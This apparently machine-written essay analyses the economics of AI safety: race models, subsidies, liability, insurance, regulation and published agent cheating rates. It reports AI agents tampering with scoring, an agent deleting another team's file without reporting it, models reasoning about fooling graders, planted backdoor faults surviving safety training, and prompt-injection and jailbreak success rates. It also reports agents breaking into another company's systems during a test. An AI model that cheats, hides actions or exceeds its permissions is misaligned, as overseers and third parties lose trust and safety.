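A high θ means a large safety tax. Better performance does not make safety harder if θ is zero, and makes it easier if θ is negative. Jensen and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars may be like this, because few people would buy one that drove well but not safely.

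With two developers, the chance that the first wins the market is its share of total performance:

q₁ = p₁ ÷ (p₁ + p₂)

In the main version either developer can cause a disaster, whoever wins, so the chance of avoiding one is

σ = [s₁ ÷ (1 + s₁)] × [s₂ ÷ (1 + s₂)]

Each developer then chooses its spending to maximise

u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p)

Winning is worth 1, the developer loses d in a disaster, and a unit of computing costs r. Jensen and colleagues looked for pairs of choices that neither developer would want to change, and reached four results.

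1. When the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α ÷ β, and less likely if θ is smaller.
2. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. The other developer can no longer compete, so the favoured one can afford to concentrate on safety.
3. If one developer is better at producing performance, a moderate subsidy does more for safety when it goes to that developer, provided θ is high. If θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, the subsidy should go to the weaker one, because a wide gap pushes the weaker one to cut corners. When θ is very high, paying neither is best.
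4. Suppose that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that one developer believes safety is much harder to achieve than the other does. Subsidising the more cautious developer is then better than subsidising its rival. If the difference in caution is small, subsidising the cautious one often raises the risk.

The last result arises because even a cautious developer is competing for the market. Cheaper computing leads it to buy more performance as well as more safety, and with a high θ the extra performance makes its system harder to secure. Its rival becomes more likely to lose and may spend less on safety.

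### A numerical case

The numbers below are invented, but each row except the last is an equilibrium of the model in which either developer can cause a disaster. Both α and β are one half, B is 1, a disaster costs each developer a third of the prize, and a unit of computing costs 0.00844. With a trade-off (θ = 2 and A = 18), each developer starts by buying 4 units for safety and 4 for performance. Without one (θ = 0 and A = 4.5), each starts by buying 4 units for safety and 12 for performance. In both cases each developer has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, so the chance that at least one does is 19 percent.

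| Change | Risk of disaster, θ = 2 | Risk of disaster, θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Computing at half price for one developer | 19.6% | 17.2% |
| Computing at half price for both | 20.6% | 15.2% |
| Safety spending becomes twice as productive | 15.5% | 12.2% |
| The same, if neither developer changed its spending | 10.2% | 10.2% |

In the second row with θ = 2, the subsidised developer more than doubles its safety computing, from 4 units to 8.7. It also raises its performance computing from 4 to 6.1, and on net its odds of avoiding a disaster fall from 9 to about 8.7. The rival shifts a little computing from safety to performance, and its odds fall by about as much. The developers in this example are identical, but making the subsidised one slightly more cautious would barely change the result.

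The last two rows test the proposal to make safety cheaper. When the same spending buys twice the safety, both developers save some of the money, and with θ = 2 they also put more computing into performance. The risk falls by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 8.8 if they had kept spending as before, so competition cancels more than half of the benefit in this example. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a worse case, in which every company learns of a safety breakthrough but the systems they deploy several years later are as risky as before.

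Jensen and colleagues solved the model for many combinations of values and checked that each of their four results held, but they did not prove the results. They also assume that performance matters only for winning, and that no developer enters or leaves the market. The model is more useful for showing that a sensible subsidy can backfire than for predicting whether a particular one would.

### When the speed of the race matters more than safety spending

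Safety research takes time as well as money. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Li Gan, 2026) models three companies developing AI from the point where it can do the work of machine learning engineers to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race at full speed, this takes 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent, a figure Li Gan takes from a scenario rather than from data. Requiring every company to put 25 percent of its computing into safety, up from 5 percent, cuts the risk to 53.6 percent. If the companies instead follow a common rule that stretches the period to 69 months, the risk is 4.1 percent.

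These percentages depend on assumptions that nobody can check. The gap between the two policies is large because the model treats safety as knowledge that builds up over time and protects every later AI system, so a slower pace leaves time to learn more before the most dangerous systems arrive. If safety research could make up for lost time with more computing, the gap would be smaller. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), considers taking the computing for safety from paying customers. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period, and the company does more of the safety work early, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent. That is within one percentage point of the risk under the best rule tested that also cut capability research.

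Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies would slow down without being forced to. In their model, safety improves at a steady rate, and a company that pushes its capabilities beyond what is safe exposes both companies to a disaster that would end their profits. Both companies race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high, and in between either outcome can be an equilibrium. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, but racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of danger even when safety improves almost as fast as capabilities can. Restraint becomes harder if companies can hide their newest systems from each other.

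Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleaker conclusion that a bigger potential disaster does nothing to discourage the race. The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh comes from what each model assumes about a company that waits. In Tan's model, the loser gets almost nothing and suffers the disaster whoever causes it. The harm from the disaster is therefore the same whether a company moves first or second, so it doesn't affect the company's decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that pauses keeps earning money and can start again later, and its rival has its own reasons to be careful. Their assumptions suit a market in which several companies keep selling, while Tan's suit a race with one overwhelming prize.

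Tan's remedies are to make a company pay for the harm it causes or to make the winner share the prize. Cheaper safety does neither, though it would make either remedy easier for a company to comply with.

### When the buyer suffers from the fault

The outlook is better for ordinary errors. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers a company that supplies an AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies with a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers, so it will pay for a safer one. In Tsoy's analysis, an agency buys training data until a further example costs more than it saves. If doubling the data halves the number of accidents, cutting the price of data by three quarters leads each agency to use twice as much, and accidents fall by half without any new law.

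Competition between the agencies generally pushes them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The company that makes the model may spend too little, because its safety work helps every agency but each one bargains separately over its fee. Tsoy finds that a subsidy to that company could help correct this, while fines and minimum standards would raise safety but lower profits and possibly slow adoption. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, and its main version also leaves out harm to anyone other than the businesses.

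Making safety measures cheaper also helps when a developer has agreed to accept them up to some cost limit. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a company that gives in to safety-minded staff and outsiders until the cost reaches a threshold, and picks the measures that reduce risk most for their cost. Suppose the threshold is 3 percent of the computing bill, and two independent measures each halve the risk at a cost of 2 percent. The company adopts one of them. If researchers cut the cost of each to 1.5 percent, the company adopts both, and the remaining risk falls from a half to a quarter of the original. This works only if the company does not lower its threshold. A company that lowers it in response to the saving behaves more like the developers in Jensen's model.

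### Liability, bans and the case for waiting

Gans ranks liability above taxes and taxes above bans, assuming a harm of moderate size. If each successful round of research adds 10 to a technology's value, the main analysis puts the harm between 10 and 20, so a harmful version is not worth using after one round but is worth using after two. A ban would remove this reason to keep improving it. If the harm is more than 20, no version in the model is worth using once people know it is harmful, and the argument for prohibition becomes much stronger. A catastrophe would be far above that limit, and liability would also work badly for it because no company could pay the damages.

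Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be dangerous. Some industries that have adopted it will be unable to go back if a disaster happens. An industry should switch only if

yearly gain > chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to go back × loss if it cannot

Suppose an old technology produces 1 a year and a new one 1.5, so switching gains 0.5 a year. The new technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and if it is, a disaster has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year. Half of the industries using it would then be stuck with it. The old technology improves by 1 percent a year and the new one by 3 percent, the harm after a disaster is twice what the new technology produces, and the interest rate is 5 percent. For a stuck industry, the loss compared with using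 the old technology is 100 in present value. The expected loss from a year's use is therefore 0.02 × 0.5 × 100, or 1. This exceeds the yearly gain of 0.5, so the industry should wait even though the new technology is already more productive.

Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that the technology is dangerous. With these figures, the industry should switch once that chance falls below 10 percent. If the new technology improves by 4 percent a year instead of 3, the loss rises to 175 and the chance has to fall below 5.7 percent before the industry should switch. It can therefore be right to adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly, because the harm it could do grows along with its usefulness.

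Private companies adopt a new technology too early when they bear only part of the harm it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax set separately for each industry can correct this. A government that cannot set separate taxes can still improve matters by forbidding the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough. Companies are likely to switch to a new AI system when it reaches cost parity, but in this model cost parity is a poor guide to when they should switch.

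### Safeguards that someone can remove

Solar power could become cheaper than coal because a solar panel does not need a coal plant to run. An AI filter, however, is added to a system that can run without it, so in the switching condition S equals H plus the cost of the filter. Anything that makes the underlying model cheaper lowers S and H by the same amount, and the unsafe version stays cheaper however little the filter costs. Pasteurised milk has the same problem, since a dairy that skips the heating saves fuel and equipment. Milk is therefore a closer precedent for AI filters than solar power is, and governments eventually made pasteurisation compulsory.

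People other than the developer may also remove a safeguard. A company that publishes a model for anyone to run cannot keep the filter in place, as it could if it ran the model on its own computers.

Advocates of cheap safety can answer that safety should come from the way a system works. An assistant that understands instructions and follows them reliably is both safer and more useful, so nobody gains by removing that ability. This is Jensen and colleagues' case of a low or negative θ, in which subsidies are much less likely to backfire. Some larger models gained an "alignment bonus" from training on human feedback, which gives the idea some support.

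The answer works for faults that annoy the customer. A business will pay to avoid an assistant that deletes its files or invents legal advice. But someone who wants help making a weapon would prefer a system that never refuses, and reliability makes such a system more dangerous. When the harm falls on strangers, safety will often remain an addition that the user would be happy to do without.

Where safety can be built in, the timing of support for it matters. Gans writes that heavy-water nuclear reactors were probably safer than light-water ones and at first cheaper to run. The United States Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, private companies invested in the same design for power stations, and the alternatives fell behind. A safer kind of AI system would face a similar disadvantage if it received funding only after developers had spent years improving another kind.

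### One unsafe system among many safe ones

If solar power takes half of coal's market, the harm from coal smoke falls by roughly half, because each coal plant does only a little of the damage. With AI, the last unsafe developer might still be able to do most of the damage.

Jensen and colleagues' two ways of counting risk show how much this matters. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, a careless one has a 50 percent chance, and cheap safety helps raise the careful developer's chance of winning the market from 50 to 90 percent.

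| Who can cause a disaster | Risk at 50% | Risk at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winner | 25.5% | 5.9% |
| Either developer | 50.5% | 50.5% |

Displacement works much as it did for coal if only the winning developer is dangerous. But if the losing developer can be dangerous too, the careful one's success does not reduce the danger unless the careless one changes its behaviour or stops.

There are reasons to think the truth is often closer to the first row. The most powerful systems need a lot of money and computing power, which a developer with few customers may be unable to afford. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of technology races between countries, finds that a lagging country that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Many harms from AI, including bad advice and biased decisions, also grow with the number of users,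 so taking customers away from a careless company directly reduces these harms.

Those points are persuasive for ordinary harms but much less so for severe ones. Many developers may be able to build in a few years what only the richest companies can build now, and a developer that loses most of its customers can still release what it has made. Displacement can reduce the number of dangerous developers, but somebody still has to stop the rest.

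### What buyers can see

A person choosing between two AI systems can compare their prices as easily as a power company can read the price of gas in a contract, but cannot tell which system would help a terrorist or deceive its developer. This makes it hard for the maker of the safer system to charge more for it, and a rival can claim the same safety without paying for it.

Milk buyers faced this problem too, because infected milk can look and taste normal. *The Relation of the Milk Supply to Infant Disease* (Carrick, 1915) describes how New York State required local health officers to inspect every dairy farm at least once a year and score it out of 100. Milk from farms that passed went on sale with a label showing one of seven grades. Steinhardt's public scores for AI models would do a similar job, and he notes that developers already compete for high places in published rankings of how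 much users like their models.

An AI model is harder to inspect than a dairy. In Canale's experiments, a planted fault usually survived safety training that did not include its trigger. A test that leaves out the trigger could also miss such a fault. A model's explanation of its answer can't replace inspection, because the explanation is also generated text and may not match the computation that produced the answer. A misleading score could be worse than no score if buyers relied on it.

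A reliable score also affects sales only if buyers care about what it measures. Fuel economy ratings helped sell efficient cars because drivers saved money on petrol, and parents pay more for a safer child seat because their own child will sit in it. Most businesses gain nothing from a model that is better at refusing to help someone attack other people. New York denied permits to farms that scored below 40, however cheap their milk was, rather than leaving the choice entirely to customers.

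## What now pushes AI developers towards safety: buyers, courts and rules

Since the start of December 2026, anyone choosing an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) has been able to look up how often it cheats. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI testing company Gray Swan, gives the share of test runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with whatever scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

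If honest agents were expensive to build, or if buyers paid extra for them, the models that cheat least should cost the most.

### Do the models that cheat less cost more?

Developers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, with one price for text the model reads and another for text it writes. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives the price of Anthropic's best public model, and *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) compares it with the company's cheaper Opus. The OpenAI prices come from two 2026 pages on ModelIndex, a price-tracking site: *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* and *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed*.

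| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Price per million tokens, read / written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | $8 / $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | $2 / $10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | $8 / $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | Half the price of Fable 5.2 |

In this small group of models, the cheating rate seems to depend more on which company built the model than on its price. Sol costs a quarter as much as Astra and cheats about as rarely. Opus costs half as much as Fable and cheats at a similar rate. Fable and Astra cost the same, yet Fable cheated five times as often. Even this pattern is uncertain because the margins of error are wide, with Faisal reporting a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5.

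Other developers' models did much worse. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. A company can therefore sell a leading model that rarely cheats, but some companies sell models that cheat in more than half of runs. Astra, Fable, Neon, Grok and Flash cannot show how price and safety are related in general, because they also differ in age, size and maker. Age seems to matter a good deal. Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, against 4.1 percent for its successor, and all of Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in less than 20 percent. List prices are also an imperfect guide to what a job costs, because one model may use far more tokens than another.

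Anthropic's prices allow a cleaner comparison because, according to Vonk, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model under two names. Fable has strict safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can buy it. Mythos has looser safeguards, and customers can get it only through a verification programme. Both cost $8 and $40, so although Anthropic pays something to run the filters, a customer saves nothing by choosing the less restricted version. Most customers use the safer version because Anthropic won't sell them the other one, and that restriction is closer to a private mandate than to a price advantage.

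A price cut can also hide part of the safety tax. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered Astra's price while tightening its cybersecurity safeguards, which OpenAI says may interfere with some legitimate security testing. Astra became cheaper for most customers, but a security tester may now pay less for a model that refuses part of the work.

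### Open-weight models and other tests

Gray Swan tested four open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to run, often at low cost. They cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 percent of runs and also did badly on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, puts the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds at 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google's newest models are among the best at resisting these attacks but trail on cheating, so a buyer cannot treat either ranking as a measure of general safety.

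The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found similar weaknesses when it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The centre also found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than a DeepSeek model for work of similar quality, which would make the less safe model the more expensive one. However, the centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, and both countries' models have changed a great deal since.

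Results also depend on who writes the test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cybersecurity exercises in which models had to find hidden strings of text without breaking the rules. All five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in about 14 percent of cases. Newer models from the same two companies lead Gray Swan's ranking. A buyer comparing Gray Swan's 0.8 percent with AISI's 14 percent would be comparing different exercises as well as different models.

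Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and one of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Gray Swan publishes its full results for free, which lets others look for errors, but it keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

### What cheating costs the buyer

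A business has its own reason to avoid an agent that cheats, because it pays for work that the agent has not done properly. The comparison between two agents is then

full cost of a task = price + chance of cheating × loss to the buyer when the agent cheats

Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful agent charges $2 a task and cheats 1 percent of the time, while a cheap one charges $0.50 and cheats half the time. If each case of cheating costs the buyer $1, the cheap agent costs less overall, at an average of $1.00 a task against $2.01. If each case costs $10, the careful agent costs less, at $2.10 against $5.50. The two cost the same when the loss is about $3, roughly the cost of a few minutes of an employee's time. On these figures, the careful agent is the cheaper choice for work of any importance, even without regulation.

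This supports Tsoy's argument that businesses will pay to avoid faults that hurt them. There is also some evidence that real buyers bear such losses. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, mostly from people who were using them. An AI classifier rated 17.1 percent of the incidents as having a real cost to recover from and another 3.4 percent as severe. About one in six involved a destructive action. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people are more likely to post about failures than about uneventful use, so the percentages do not show how often agents do damage.

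Insisting on honest work may also give buyers some protection against more dangerous behaviour. Faisal describes research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes agents that reason explicitly about fooling whoever grades them. If the same tendency lies behind petty cheating and dangerous deception, buyers who insist on honest work give developers a reason to reduce both. But developers could also satisfy buyers by training away only the kinds of cheating that buyers notice.

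When a model harms strangers, the buyer's own loss in the formula is close to zero. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons gets past Astra's safeguards 1.4 percent of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7 percent of the time. A law firm that wants a model to summarise contracts gains nothing from the lower rate.

Even buyers who care may not be able to tell which product is better. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, model a company that supplies an AI model to two competing firms, which adapt it and sell the result to consumers. When consumers find quality hard to judge, the firms compete less on quality. In the model, policies that strengthen quality competition always leave consumers better off, whereas policies that strengthen price competition help only when computing or preparing data is expensive. Lower prices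 can reduce what each firm earns from improving its product, so it spends less on improvement. Quality competition also lowers the two firms' profits, which gives them a reason to resist public scoring that would help their customers.

There is little direct evidence on how much business buyers care about safety. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical leaders in mid-2025 and found that they changed models mainly to get better performance, not lower prices. Open-weight models handled only 13 percent of their AI work. Buyers who will pay for ability might also pay for reliability, but the survey does not show that they would pay to protect anyone else. Kolter hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top" in which developers compete on safety as well as ability. The tracker has been public for only a few days, too short a time to affect sales.

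### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts could make developers pay for harm that their customers don't notice. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI because OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

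Much depends on what counts as "foreseeable", because courts deciding whether a company was careless generally ask whether a careful one would have seen the danger coming. If the court agrees with California, developers will have to expect liability for what a model does during internal testing, before they have sold anything. In the switching condition, L would then apply to how a company develops a system as well as to the finished product. Secure test environments would become cheaper relative to the alternative, even for a developer whose customers never ask about them.

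Liability could rise even if OpenAI wins. A court might find that nobody could have predicted this incident, but the next developer to face such a claim could hardly argue the same after seeing what happened to OpenAI. Similarly, the first successful asbestos suit mattered because it showed other manufacturers what they might owe.

The suit also avoids the problem that victims often do not sue, because a state can act for the public. A business that depends on AI companies, for example, may prefer a quiet settlement to a court case. But no suit can recover the full cost of a catastrophe if that cost is more than any developer could pay.

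### What insurers will cover

Insurance could turn the risk of a lawsuit into a yearly bill that depends on how safe a system is. Suppose a cheaper agent would save a business $100,000 a year, but the business's insurer expects yearly claims of $20,000 with a careful agent and $200,000 with the cheaper one.

| Terms of the policy | Premium with the careful agent | Premium with the cheaper agent | Better choice for the business |
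|---|---|---|---|
| Premium matches expected claims | $20,000 | $200,000 | Careful, by $80,000 |
| Same premium for everyone | $110,000 | $110,000 | Cheaper, by $100,000 |
| No cover for AI | None | None | Careful, if the business foresees the claims and could pay them |

Many American businesses may be moving towards the last row. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. A business whose insurer adopts the clause must bear the risk itself or buy separate cover. That gives it a reason to choose its AI supplier carefully, but only if it notices the exclusion before something goes wrong. Insurers have started excluding AI claims much earlier than they did asbestos claims, which they excluded only after the claims had arrived.

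Specialist policies come closer to the first row. Armilla, which began selling AI cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025, assesses a model before insuring it and pays if the model later performs much worse than it did at the start. It might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 percent to 85 percent, but might not if an agent that cheated half the time when the policy began still does. The cover therefore protects a buyer more against a model getting worse than against choosing a bad one, unless Armilla refuses to insure the bad model or charges more for it.

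AI developers have trouble buying enough insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover only a tenth of a $3 billion claim. A developer has to pay whatever its insurance doesn't cover, which gives it more reason to be careful as long as it has the money.

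### The rules now in force

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that uncertain liability paralyses companies, while clear rules let them plan. Current rules vary widely in how clear they are and how they affect developers' choices.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on apps that create fake nude images of people, and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Began to apply on 2 December | Removes an option |
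| EU duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Will raise costs, and remove the option of selling a system that does not comply |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Applied since August 2025 | Raises costs |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Raises costs slightly |
| US government access to models before release | Voluntary on paper | Can add delay; officials have also removed an option |

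The first two entries come from the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the European Union's AI Act. They took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to begin. Companies that had prepared in time had already paid for tests and paperwork that slower competitors could now put off for at least 16 months. American refiners who had bought equipment to replace lead defended the lead limit for this reason. The delay may also weaken the incentive to invent cheaper ways of complying, since firms worked on CFC substitutes largely because they expected the limits to hold.

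The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. California's SB 53 requires large developers of advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a developer with yearly revenue of $10 billion, the largest European fine would be $300 million, 300 times the maximum Californian penalty for one violation.

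SB 53 probably has more effect through lawsuits and reputation than through its own penalties. A fine of $1 million is small beside the cost of delay, which was $50 million a month in the earlier example, so a developer that considered only the fine would release the model and pay. But the law also produces a written record of what each developer promised, which buyers, journalists and plaintiffs can compare with what happened.

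The American arrangement for government access to models before release is the hardest to classify. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models for up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis in *Lawfare*, a publication on national security law, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

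Losing a product for 19 days gives a developer a strong incentive to secure approval, but not necessarily to make its models safer. A refiner in 1985 knew that the limit would be 0.1 grams of lead per gallon and could work out the cheapest way to meet it. In early November 2026, by contrast, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. If developers do not know what standard their models have to meet, they cannot tell which safety work would make approval more likely, and they may spend money on good relations with officials instead.

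Abiri argues that well-designed rules often help innovation. He cites companies that say good governance has streamlined their work, and he credits environmental standards with producing carmakers such as Tesla and BYD. The history of CFC substitutes also supports his case. Much of the research behind this argument concerns pollution, where regulators could measure emissions. Regulators can require AI developers to test for hidden faults, but no one yet has a reliable test.

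### Delays that developers chose

Some developers have slowed down without being ordered to. According to the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic had paused its riskiest reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for achieving results) by September 2026. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

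OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It had announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning in August. OpenAI has since cut live internet access from its frontier training and built a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Customers do not pay more for a model because its developer delayed training it by six weeks. An account based only on relative price would not predict that these companies would accept higher costs while their rivals were free to continue. Their motives may still be partly commercial. OpenAI's pauses came after incidents that could lead to lawsuits, and a company that might lose a product to export controls has reason to look careful. Anthropic's announcement is harder to explain by commercial motives, though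 it also has customers and officials to impress.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, so the training run will start later but with better methods. Other companies are also still training models. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, which suggests that competitors would soon match any capabilities a cautious leader held back.

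The forecast estimates only when dangerous capabilities will arrive, and doesn't account for how safe Anthropic's model will be by then. The delay may therefore achieve more than the forecast implies if Anthropic uses the time to fix a fault it would otherwise have trained into the model.

Anthropic has also made a potentially more expensive commitment. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The current filters add only about 1 percent to its computing costs, but until it has better ones, it loses the sales of any model it could otherwise have released. The pause gives Anthropic a strong reason to improve the filters quickly, but it is self-imposed, so competitors with weaker filters can still release new models and take its customers.
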